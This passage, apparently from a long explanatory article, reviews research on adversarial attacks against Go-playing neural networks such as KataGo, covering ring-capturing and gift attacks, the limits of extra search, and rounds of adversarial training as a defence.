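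In one game on the project's website, the adversary began the inside group at move 17 and the transformer completed its ring at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captured the inside group, which would normally help to save the ring. But the adversary played back into the space and built a new inside group. The ring was lost by move 283, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine, the team's expert, also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with a cyclic attack. He made sure his surrounding groups had plenty of liberties.

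These results rule out the idea that rings cause trouble only for networks with short-range layers. Double counting is still possible, since a transformer could also combine partial counts over several layers and count some liberties more than once. The experiments by Ye and colleagues on connected points show that transformers can learn a shortcut even when they could represent the exact method. The transformer may also be making a different mistake that affects the same shapes.

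However, the results suggest a shared cause. The adversary trained to exploit KataGo also won games against the transformer without further training, which would be a strange coincidence if the two networks failed for unrelated reasons. Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network as a control, with much the same settings as the transformer. The adversary trained against the transformer was very successful against this network too, so its attack doesn't depend on how transformers work.

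Adding a few layers to the transformer, which has 16, seems unlikely to stop it misjudging rings. If it were just too shallow to analyse them, it should be more reliable on smaller boards, where there is less to analyse. But the fine-tuned adversary still beat it on 13-by-13 boards, and at 512 visits the transformer misjudged a ring position that Tseng and colleagues built on an 11-by-11 board, which covers only about 36 patches. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design could solve the problem.

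### Mixing both kinds of layer

Ju and colleagues combined the two designs in ResTNet, the network that recognised ladders better than a convolutional one. The version they tested on full-size boards has seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. They trained it and a network of ten convolutional blocks on the same million games by strong human players, then compared the two.

Ju and colleagues gave a convolutional network and ResTNet an output head that, like KataGo's, predicts which player will own each point, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. They then measured the average squared error of these predictions on 24 of the cyclic adversary's games against KataGo. The error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Predicting 0 everywhere, which favors neither player, would give an error of about 1. The convolutional network therefore often strongly favored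 the wrong player, while ResTNet did no better on average than predicting 0 everywhere.

In a second test, both networks played the adversary from 24 positions that already had a ring on the board. Each network played 30 games from each position, or 720 games. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. Both networks had the same training data, so the change in architecture lowered the attack's success rate.

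This improvement may not hold against a new attack. Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet only against the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The same adversary won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer, but the version that trained against the transformer won 78%. A network that usually beats an old adversary can therefore still lose most of its games to a new one. The transformer's percentages aren't directly comparable with ResTNet's, because the games against the transformer started from an empty board.

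Ju and colleagues also examined attention in the transformer blocks, the weights that determine how much each point draws on every other point. In one example, a point drew only on white stones across the board that survived to the end of the game. This suggests that the network combines information from distant parts of the board about which stones will live. But the researchers selected this example from many possible attention maps and didn't test whether changing the weights would change the network's judgment of a ring.

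### Self-play with too little variety

Convolutional layers are no longer a sufficient explanation, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only itself faces an equally strong opponent that evaluates positions the same way. This may discourage exploration, so the network can settle on a method of judging groups that works when the program plays itself but fails on rings. They also mention that the weakness could come from deep learning in general.

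The networks seem to learn the mistake during training, along with ordinary Go skill. Both the vision transformer and the convolutional control became vulnerable to the original adversary early on and showed no sign of becoming less so as they grew stronger. At equal strength, the transformer seemed slightly more resistant. However, the adversary's strategy relies on an opponent that plays roughly like KataGo, so a weaker network may also survive by playing differently.

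The self-play explanation is that large rings are rare in the training games and that both sides make the same mistake about them. Training on more ring positions would address the rarity, but the shared mistake might persist until a different opponent or a deeper search exposed it.

ResTNet's convolutional counterpart learned from human games. Strong human players would usually capture a ring when they could, so the results of their games should mostly train the network to judge rings correctly. The network still misjudged rings badly. Self-play therefore doesn't seem necessary for the error, and a shortage of rings in the data may be enough. Wu reports that KataGo's predictions for many rings changed sharply once a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games started from ring positions. KataGo was still playing against itself, so this also supports rarity as the explanation.

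Self-play may still contribute to the problem. A program that regularly faced opponents looking for its weaknesses would see more rings, because some of those opponents would discover the attack. Other training methods search for weaknesses more deliberately. Policy-space response oracles, for example, build up a collection of strategies and train each new one against a mixture of the others. Tseng and colleagues suggest that such methods might discover the cyclic attack and train the weakness away, but they didn't test any of them.

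They also did not test the self-play explanation directly. A direct test would require training three networks with the same architecture and amount of computing. The first would play only itself, and the second would play varied opponents. The third would play only itself but start some games from ring positions, so that its training included as many rings as the second's. Researchers would then train a new adversary against each network. If the second network resisted better than the third, the variety of opponents would matter beyond the number of rings. These networks could be much smaller than KataGo, since the convolutional control was already highly vulnerable after 121 GPU-days of training.

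## What extra search repairs and what it leaves broken

KataGo's network misevaluates rings, but its tree search applies the rules of Go exactly. Once the search reaches the capture of a ring, the loss counts regardless of what the network predicted earlier. Wang and colleagues point out that an unlimited search would evaluate every move perfectly. But a search of realistic length covers only a tiny part of the tree, and the network's outputs determine which part.

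### How search can overlook a capture

Suppose that KataGo is playing Black and its ring is in danger. One move would save the ring, but the network treats the ring as safe, so the policy head gives that move a probability of only 0.001. It gives a move elsewhere a probability of 0.6. Both moves seem to win easily, with average values of 0.985 and 0.99 on the scale from −1 to 1. The search has made 1,600 visits below the root, 1,500 of them to the favoured move. With α set to 1, the selection formula gives these scores:

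| Move | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured move | 0.99 + 0.6 × 40 / 1,501 | 1.006 |
| Saving move, before its first visit | 0.985 + 0.001 × 40 / 1 | 1.025 |
| Saving move, after one visit | 0.985 + 0.001 × 40 / 2 | 1.005 |

The search tries the saving move once and then goes back to the favoured move. It returns to the saving move occasionally, because the bonus grows with the total number of visits. If the values stayed the same, the saving move would get only about 8 of the first 10,000 visits and 180 of the first million. KataGo also lowers the value it assigns to untried moves, and a reduction of 0.02 would be enough to postpone even the first visit.

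More visits to the saving move would confirm that it wins, but the favoured move would still look slightly better. To show that the favoured move loses, the search has to find White's capture among the replies to it. The network treats the ring as safe in those positions too, so it may also give White's capturing moves low probabilities.

A simple model shows how quickly this becomes a problem. If all the moves in a position seem equally good, the selection formula gives each one a share of the visits roughly equal to its policy probability. A particular sequence of d moves with probabilities π₁ to π_d then gets its first visit after about

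1 / (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_d)

visits. If each move has a probability of 5%, a sequence of three moves takes about 8,000 visits to reach and a sequence of eight takes about 26 billion. Real captures are often easier to find, because some of the moves are obvious and the value head may recognise the danger before the last one.

Once the search reaches the capture, KataGo's estimate can change quickly. A single result of −1 lowers the favoured move's average only from 0.99 to 0.9887. But the search concentrates on White's best replies, so it visits the capture more often, and four such results bring the average below 0.985. The saving move then starts to collect visits. But KataGo chooses its move mainly by visit count, so it may still play the losing move if it finds the capture near the end of its search.

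A search can fail even when it examines the saving move. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a user analysed a position from one of the adversary's games and found that KataGo gave every legal move at least 50 of its 10,000 visits. With the visits spread so thinly, no move gets a deep search, so the program may not look far enough ahead to see why the other moves lose.

Researchers knew about this kind of failure before neural networks dominated Go. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) examined UCT, an earlier tree search that also concentrates on moves that have done well so far. In chess, UCT often fell into traps, positions where a natural-looking move loses to a precise reply. These traps were common even in grandmaster games. Even with a good evaluation function, UCT played worse than a shallow search that checked every move.

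UCT had been much more successful in Go than in chess, and the 2012 paper suggested that the two games have different kinds of search trees. The cyclic adversary makes Go more like chess in this respect by building positions that contain traps. The theoretical guarantees for tree search help little here. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 that the number of steps UCT needs can, in the worst case, grow faster than exponentially with the tree's depth.

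### Win rates against heavier search

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, using 600 visits per move, against the undefended KataGo with increasing amounts of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96% to 98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% |

KataGo clearly did better at a million visits than at 4,096. The further drop in the adversary's win rate, to 72% at ten million visits, could be chance, since there were only 50 games at each of the two higher settings. The adversary still won by large margins. Of the eight games at ten million visits shown in *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5.

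Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits per move when it beat professionals. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that search makes KataGo more robust but isn't a practical defence by itself.

They also give three reasons why the adversary's falling win rate may exaggerate how much search improves KataGo's judgment of rings. The adversary predicts the replies of a KataGo that doesn't search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. A KataGo with heavy search also plays differently from the opponents the adversary trained against, which used at most 131,072 visits. Finally, KataGo might lose less often because it forms fewer rings, without getting better at defending them.

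Good evidence supports the first of these. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary lost nine, but in five of those it had already trapped the ring and had a winning position before it made a mistake that let the ring escape. Wang and colleagues went back to the last winning position in each of these five games and had the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search instead of only its policy head. Simulating ten visits was enough to find the right move in two positions, 100 visits in three and 100,000 in all five. Winning those five games would have raised the adversary's win rate from 82% to 92%.

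The adversary can predict KataGo's moves better with relatively little compute. Simulating 100 KataGo visits at each step of a 600-visit search adds about 60,000 visits per move, far fewer than the million KataGo was using. By contrast, giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own didn't help.

To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran the ten-million-visit search on 1,024 parallel threads, compared with 10 threads for a million visits. A program usually plays worse with more threads for the same number of visits, so the attack might have won less than 72% of the games if the program had made its ten million visits one after another.

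### The same positions with more search

To avoid most of these complications, Wang and colleagues studied individual positions in which the adversary's later play couldn't affect the result. The team's expert chose ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still win. The researchers then ran KataGo on those positions with more visits and recorded its top-ranked move. Some moves were inconclusive, typically strong threats that White had to answer but that only postponed the decision.

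They did the same with six positions in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's mistake. The last column of the table gives the results for these shorter traps.

| Visits | Winning move (of 10) | Inconclusive | Losing move | Short traps solved (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
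| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The zeros at 1,600 visits result from how the researchers chose the positions, since KataGo had already lost those games at that setting. The improvement with more search is still informative because the position and the network stay the same. At 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions, so more search repairs many of these mistakes.

Extra search repairs these failures slowly. With 5,000 visits, KataGo solved none of the six short traps, although the capture was only three moves away. It still failed on the hardest one at a million visits and solved it at 2.5 million. A position with 150 legal moves has about 3.3 million possible three-move sequences, so in the hardest case KataGo's guided search needed nearly as many visits as it would take to try them all.

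More search also didn't always improve KataGo's choice of move. In one of the ten positions, it found a winning move at 50,000 visits, switched to an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to a winning move at 250,000. This single switch isn't enough to show lookahead pathology, an effect known since the 1980s in which looking further ahead can make a program's decisions worse. The search is partly random, and the inconclusive move didn't lose.

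The swings in KataGo's estimates during the ko fight mentioned earlier may have a related cause. At 4,096 visits per move, its estimated chance of winning went from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250, then back above 99% at move 254. The search may have repeatedly found the capture and then missed it as the position changed. Or both players may have made mistakes in the ko fight, so that the correct result kept changing. Telling these explanations apart would require an exact analysis of each position.

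The ten positions came from games against an older version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The expert also preferred positions with clear right and wrong moves. We therefore can't infer from the eight successes how often half a million visits would save KataGo against the final adversary, which trained much more against heavy search.

### Longer traps and a billion visits

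The final adversary's captures appear to take longer. Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 25 of the older adversary's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 25 of the final adversary's wins at ten million visits. They replaced one unusual game that contained a triple ko. In each game, they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the fastest possible capture of the ring, including any delaying moves that KataGo had played.

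| KataGo's visits | Mean moves to capture | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 6.36 | 2.87 |
| 10 million | 8.36 | 2.69 |

A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.014). The six traps that took three moves were all in the lower-search games, while every trap in the higher-search games took at least five. The expert also found the positions from the higher-search games more complicated, with more plausible moves to consider.

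This fits the simple model, in which each extra move multiplies the number of visits needed to find the capture. But the two sets of games differ in both KataGo's search and the version of the adversary. Wang and colleagues think the adversary learned to prefer longer traps during its extra training. With heavy search, KataGo might also have avoided the shorter traps, leaving mostly long ones among the adversary's wins. They consider this a small effect because the adversary won most of its games. Playing the final adversary against both settings would separate the two explanations.

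The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from randomly chosen games it had lost at a million visits. Each position was its last chance to win the game. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. At the speed reported for ten million visits, each move would take more than four days on high-end consumer hardware.

A search of a million visits had already failed in these positions, so they are harder than typical ring positions. With only five positions tested, the five failures show, at 95% confidence, only that a billion visits would fail in at least about 48% of such positions. However, the adversary won 82% of its games at a million visits, so positions like these aren't rare in its games.

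If the network's evaluations of the positions before the capture share an error, averaging them can't remove it, which would explain the failures at a billion visits. However, the test doesn't show that the error is about the ring.

### Inference-compute robustness

Tseng and colleagues proposed a measure of how well a program uses extra search to overcome an attack. They define a program's inference-compute robustness against an opponent as the rate at which its win rate rises with more computing per move. Its overall robustness is the lowest of these rates among the opponents considered, so a program that easily overcomes nine attacks with more search but not the tenth still has low robustness.

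For comparison, researchers play each program against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed as the program's own search increases. A program lacks inference-compute robustness if it needs much more search to beat an adversary than to beat its copy.

The strength estimates by Wang and colleagues imply that each doubling of visits adds about 150 Elo points to the original KataGo's strength. At that rate, an ordinary opponent that won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits should win only roughly 4% at a million, but the adversary won 82%. The gain from each doubling may shrink at very high visit counts, but it would have to shrink a great deal to explain the difference.

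Tseng and colleagues tested several programs with defences against the cyclic attack, including KataGo networks that had trained on ring positions and the vision transformer. Even with a lot of search, none was highly robust against the strongest adversaries. At 65,536 visits, the most successful adversary against each program still won 35% to 78% of its games, depending on the program.

Search worked much better against some other attacks. Two cyclic adversaries won 81% and 91% of their games against the defended program at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. More search also helped considerably against an attack that doesn't involve rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a repetition rule then stops it from recapturing. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that both the policy and value heads miss this danger, but only two or three moves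 ahead, so search corrects it more easily than mistakes about rings.

These three adversaries could win even when they searched less than their opponents. They normally used 600 visits against 512. When Tseng and colleagues switched off the adversaries' search completely, the adversaries still won between 13% and 29% of their games. With 64 visits, they won between 55% and 91%.

It is hard to predict which attacks will survive more search. The strongest adversaries against the defended KataGo networks had trained only against opponents with up to 512 visits, yet they still worked at 65,536 visits. The three weaker ones had trained up to the same limit but failed at higher visit counts. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the successful adversaries may have had more training, or may have benefited from starting with an adversary that already beat a searching program. Neither explanation fits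 every case. A defender is therefore not guaranteed to be safe even when searching more than an attacker has the compute to train against.

### Exact look-ahead with learned guidance

Tree search is general in principle, because it can discover a capture by following the rules far enough, without any concept of a ring or a safe group. A commenter on the forum post where David Wu proposed his double-counting hypothesis, originally titled *Go has been un-solved*, similarly argued that very large searches should find the right move in the limit, and that they change how a program plays even when its network stays the same.

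At feasible compute budgets, KataGo's search still has the same blind spots as its network. The policy and value heads use the same underlying layers, so an error about a ring can affect both which moves the search explores and how it evaluates them.

Searching without the policy head's guidance would avoid part of this problem, but only for short traps. With 150 legal moves, there are about 2 × 10^17 sequences of eight moves. KataGo can search that deep only by skipping almost all of them, and it has no way to determine in advance which of the skipped sequences will matter.

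The same limitation affects training. KataGo's volunteer training run used 1,500 visits for its full searches and 250 for its shorter ones, but even 5,000 visits solved none of the six short traps in the position study. Self-play searches would probably miss traps like these, and the policy head would then learn to imitate those searches. A search of 1,500 visits may solve easier ring positions, but self-play also has to produce them often enough for the network to learn from them.

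A modest improvement in the network could make search much more effective. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* argued that the network needs only a roughly correct assessment of a position, because search can work out the details. The simple model supports this for short traps. If a trap depends on three moves that each have a policy probability of 2%, the search needs about 125,000 visits to reach the end of it. Raising each probability to 10% reduces that to 1,000. An eight-move trap would still take about 100 million visits at 10% per move, so for the longest traps the network would have to detect the danger well before the capture.

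## Whether training on the failures teaches the concept

Extra search corrects KataGo's mistakes about rings only slowly, so the obvious alternative is to train the network on rings. KataGo's developers have done this since December 2022, and Tseng and colleagues later trained it more intensively. Both attempts also test the earlier prediction that a network with a general concept would apply what it learned to new rings, while one that relies on heuristics would learn little beyond the rings in its training data.

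Most of the evidence comes from training a new adversary against the repaired network. This is a harsh test, because training can find any kind of ring that still works, and the adversary then builds it in game after game. A network that judged 99% of new rings correctly could still lose most of its games if the adversary learned to build rings from the other 1%. A high win rate for the adversary shows that the network still misjudges some rings, but not how many. Adversaries trained against a different network are a better guide to the number, because their training didn't tailor their rings to the network under test.

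### KataGo's training on ring positions

From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's volunteer training run started from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The first positions were written by hand, based on the original adversary's strategy. Go players online then found other kinds of ring, and as the developers added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The developers kept it small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

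The training worked against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues tested a KataGo network from May 2023 that had received five months of this training. Playing without search, it lost 119 of 2,050 games (5.8%), whereas the 2022 network had lost every game. When it searched with 32 visits per move, it lost none of 50 games. The improvement without search shows that the network itself had changed.

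Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against networks that had trained on rings. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues continued this contest by training an adversary over several months against each new KataGo network as it came out, ending with one from December 2023. The adversary won 65% of its games against a network from later that month at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536. The stones inside its rings formed nearly the same shape every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer kinds of ring that worked, so the adversary had to be more exact.

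In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this adversary's games to the training data. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues went back to the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and its rings were larger and more oblong.

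| KataGo network | Total cost of adversary (GPU-days) | Share of network's training cost | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no ring training | 2,223 | 10% | 97% | not reported |
| May 2023 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% | 56% |

Each adversary's training total includes the training of the earlier adversaries it started from. Measured by training data, the May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much ring training as the May 2023 network, yet it lost more often. Several times more of the same training didn't stop the attack, but this doesn't show that KataGo was getting worse, because the adversaries had different training schedules.

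The adversary that used large rings also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, even though it hadn't trained against that network. The adversary that had trained against it won 27%. The December network therefore already had the weakness to large rings, but the adversary trained against it had learned a different attack.

A person can exploit these networks too. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the exact inside shape and beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. With the larger rings, he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He struggled most to make the inside group large without letting KataGo invade it or connect the ring to its other stones.

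### An attack that gives KataGo nothing to gain

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that didn't involve rings. They took a version of the adversary that had not yet learned to build them and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned what they call the gift attack and won 91% of its games at 512 visits. Its training took about 1,860 GPU-days in total, 6% of the compute used to train the network.

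The small position below illustrates the idea. KataGo plays White, and it is White's turn.

```
    A B C D E
 5  O O O . .
 4  X X O . .
 3  . X O . .
 2  X X O . .
 1  . O . O .
```

Black's group has one eye, at A3, and no way to make a second. If Black plays A1, White connects at C1 and can capture the whole group next. White can therefore treat the group as dead and play elsewhere. Suppose that White plays A1 instead:

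1. The white stones on A1 and B1 now have only one liberty, C1. Black plays there and captures both.
2. White wants to play B1 and capture the black stone on C1. But this would restore the board to how it was before White played A1, so the superko rule forbids it.
3. White has to play somewhere else first. Unless that move makes a bigger threat, Black plays B1 and has two eyes, A1 and A3.

White's gift of two stones has brought a dead group to life. Without the superko rule, White could recapture, but that would only return the board to an earlier position, so White had nothing to gain from the gift with or without the rule. A person would leave the group alone or connect at C1.

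KataGo's input marks moves that superko forbids in the current position. But when White considers A1, the ban on B1 is still two moves away, so the network has to predict it. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions in such positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. He thinks the network overgeneralises. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the gift is harmless. The choice of superko rule matters in far fewer than one position in a thousand.

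This is strong evidence for a heuristic, because the network's output didn't change when the developer varied the fact that decides whether the group lives. But the case is narrow. A network could learn how a repetition rule affects two stones in a corner without learning to judge whether a large group is safe, or the reverse.

The attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to make the gift, but not enough to find what follows two or three moves later. Pelrine could manage this against KataGo without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The trained adversary still succeeded at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply beyond 1,024.

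KataGo's developer also added gift positions to the training data in February 2024, and the gift adversary then lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues don't report training a new gift adversary against that network, so it is unclear whether KataGo learned how superko affects such groups or only learned to avoid the gifts this adversary had induced.

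### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had added new rings only as other people discovered them. Tseng and colleagues tried to discover them systematically by training a KataGo network and an adversary in turn. They started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and each round had two stages:

1. The KataGo network trained on a mixture of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
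2. The adversary trained against the improved network until it won most games at a chosen level of search or used up its compute budget.

In trial runs, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play supplied 80% or less of its training data, and it learned the defence more slowly when self-play supplied 95% or more. Tseng and colleagues therefore aimed for 90%, with games against the adversary supplying the rest. The network trains only on its own moves in those games, so each one yields half as much data for the policy head as a self-play game, and 18% of games must be against the adversary to supply about 10% of the data.

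| Round | KataGo's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | The adversary's new strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | very large inside group |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | smaller ring, nearer the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | small inside group at the edge of the adversary's own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | similar plan with a larger ring |
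| 6 | 38 | 304 | little visible change |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | inside group with kos, usually two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | inside group with kos, usually one |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | small, diamond-shaped inside group |

Each new network quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It could also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games from those rounds. But it rarely won every game, even though the adversaries played ordinary Go badly.

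The repaired networks also needed search to resist attack. At 16 visits, they still lost a significant share of games to the adversary they had just trained against, and without search they were always vulnerable. Without search, the May 2023 KataGo network had lost only 5.8% of its games to the original adversary. Nine rounds of training seem to have improved the network enough for a short search to correct its remaining errors, but not enough for it to play reliably without search.

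Tseng and colleagues tested the final network against the ninth adversary, which no network had trained against. The adversary won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The ninth adversary beat every network in the series, even at 4,096 visits. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 had done badly once KataGo used 16 or more visits, which could have suggested that the networks from those rounds were secure. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck improving the first plan that partly worked.

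The final network was also slightly worse at ordinary Go. The original 2022 network beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, and Tseng and colleagues estimate the difference at 107 Elo points. Learning about rings may have taken up capacity the network had used for other things. But Tseng and colleagues had also switched off much of the variety in KataGo's normal training, including handicap games and changes in komi, so the loss of strength may have nothing to do with rings.

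### New attacks on the final network

An attacker would normally see only the final network, not the eight before it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries directly against the final network. One started from an early version that hadn't yet learned to build rings, the same version the gift adversary started from. It learned to build them anyway, and they named its strategy the atari attack because the adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari.

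The atari attack uses bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. Bamboo joints also connected the columns of stones in the position that Wang and colleagues built by hand. In a game described on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, KataGo forms its first bamboo joint at move 24, forms others at moves 28 and 52, and has a large ring by move 102.

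The adversary then surrounds the ring and threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo connects, as it would in a normal game. But the connecting move fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones the adversary had left in atari around it.

The original adversary exploited the same mistake before it discovered rings. Nine rounds of training on other rings did not teach the network to check how many liberties would remain after the connection.

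Training the atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of what the network itself took. The other new adversary was trained starting from the original cyclic one, and it passes for its first few moves. As noted earlier, the two won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Both improved little with further training.

The new adversaries' low win rates at 4,096 visits show an improvement over the 2022 network, but they don't show that the final network is safe at that setting, because the ninth adversary won 59% of its games there. The low rates may instead reflect where the new adversaries' training began. Tseng and colleagues found adversary training hard to predict. A run that has stalled may improve suddenly, as the original adversary's did, or not at all.

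### Evidence for patches and for partial understanding

People can use the same defence against every variation of the attack, but the networks trained on one variation after another and still lost to the next. This difference is the basis for arguing that the networks learned only how to counter particular variations.

Results from adversaries that had not trained against the network support the same conclusion. The ninth adversary had trained only against the networks in its own series, but it won 66% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. That network had trained on ring positions for a year. If it had learned a general way to judge rings, it should have resisted an adversary trained to exploit other networks.

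There is also evidence that the learning carried over to new rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the networks from the nine rounds against the adversary that had trained on KataGo's December 2023 network. None of them had seen its rings, but they became steadily better at beating it up to round 4. The adversary won only 5% of its games against the final network. If the networks had only learned to handle particular familiar shapes, their training shouldn't have helped against these new ones.

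The networks may have improved by playing differently, without evaluating the ring any more accurately. That adversary depended on producing nearly the same inside shape every time, so a change in the networks' play could have disrupted its attack. The networks also stopped improving against it after round 4, though their training continued for five more rounds, so the later kinds of ring added little to what they had learned from the first few.

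KataGo's developer offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, he points out that rings can differ in many ways:

- the size of the ring and of any eye it contains
- how firmly its stones are connected
- whether the inside group is alive, dead or undecided
- how many liberties each group has, and whether some depend on a ko
- whether the ring is also racing a group outside it

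Even ten such features with three possibilities each would give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Self-play explores the corresponding combinations for ordinary groups fairly well, but the developer thinks too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. Each adversary then finds one or two of the many flaws, more or less by chance, without searching for the rest.

On this account, the network can learn a lot about rings and still be easy to exploit. If, for illustration, it misjudged only 1% of those 59,049 combinations, an adversary would still have about 590 to find. So repeated defeats by new adversaries don't mean that the network has learned nothing general.

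People don't need thousands of examples to judge rings, because they can apply what they already know about eyes, liberties and capturing races. If KataGo had learned those things in an equally general way, it would need few or no examples of rings. The training has apparently taught the networks something broader than individual shapes, but it hasn't connected rings to the rest of what they have learned about groups.

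### How much an attack costs

A defence can also be useful without being perfect if it makes attacks expensive. Tseng and colleagues call this training-compute robustness. For a Go program π that uses a fixed amount of computing per move, they define it at level p as

R(π, p) = the least compute that trains an adversary to beat π in at least a share 1 − p of games

The adversary may not use more computing per move than π. At p = 0.5, for example, the measure is the least computing an attacker needs to train an opponent that wins half of its games against π, divided by the computing used to train π. This ratio is never above 1, because an attacker could always train an equal of π with as much computing as its makers used. The ratio is informative only when the attacker can't copy π's weights, since a copy would win half the games without any further training.

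Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so each successful attack gives only an upper limit. For KataGo at 4,096 visits, the known attacks give these limits at p = 0.5:

| Network | Compute of an adversary that won at least half its games | Share of network's training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the rule against early passing | 750 GPU-days | 3% |
| May 2024 | 3,671 GPU-days | 9% |
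| After nine rounds | 7,337 GPU-days | 26% |

By this measure, the compute needed for a known attack rose about fivefold with KataGo's own defence and tenfold after the nine rounds. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that each percentage point of win rate took more compute against the May 2023 network than against the original. They thought it plausible that much more training on rings could eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit.

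However, the table probably exaggerates the increase. The later totals include the compute for every earlier adversary in the chain, even those the final attack may not have needed. An attacker who already had the May 2023 adversary could have beaten the May 2024 network with another 293 GPU-days, 0.7% of the compute used to train that network. With less search, the nine rounds may not have increased the compute needed for an attack. After about 500 GPU-days, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games against the final network at 256 visits, whereas the original adversary had needed more compute to learn to exploit the 2022 network.

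Training against a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues spent 282 GPU-days training the KataGo networks and 5,114 training the adversaries, about 18 times as much. A defender who wants to train on new attacks has to find them first, and so needs compute for both. The attacker also moves last, and needs to find only one more kind of ring that works after the defender has finished training.

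### Proposed remedies

Because fixing a known attack takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Producing varied adversaries took up most of the compute, so they would need a more efficient way to do it. One option is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activations during training instead of searching for complete games that cause the same failure. Another is relaxed adversarial training, which also avoids finding a concrete input for every possible failure. Neither has been shown to work on Go.

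A larger collection of attacks would help most if the network generalised from it. If each kind of ring needed its own examples, even a hundred times as many attacks could leave gaps. Ye and colleagues got transformers to learn an exact method for connected points by changing which cases the training data contained, not just how many. The most useful collection for rings might therefore vary one feature at a time, so that a rule based on familiar shapes would keep giving wrong answers.

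Training against a population of different opponents, as policy-space response oracles do, would address the problem before the network learned a bad rule. Wang and colleagues also mention the league of opponents that DeepMind used for AlphaStar, its program for the video game *StarCraft II*. They expect these methods to need more compute than self-play. Another candidate is DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego and approximates an equilibrium strategy by changing the learning process. None of these methods guarantees that the opponents will discover large rings. The original adversary took hundreds of GPU-days to find them, even though it was looking for weaknesses.

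Tseng and colleagues also suggest dropping the assumption that the victim stays fixed. A program that kept learning while under attack could respond to a new kind of ring after losing to it a few times. By patching each weakness quickly, it could become much harder to exploit repeatedly. It wouldn't need a general concept to do this, so it might still misjudge the next ring it met.

### KataGo's networks since May 2024

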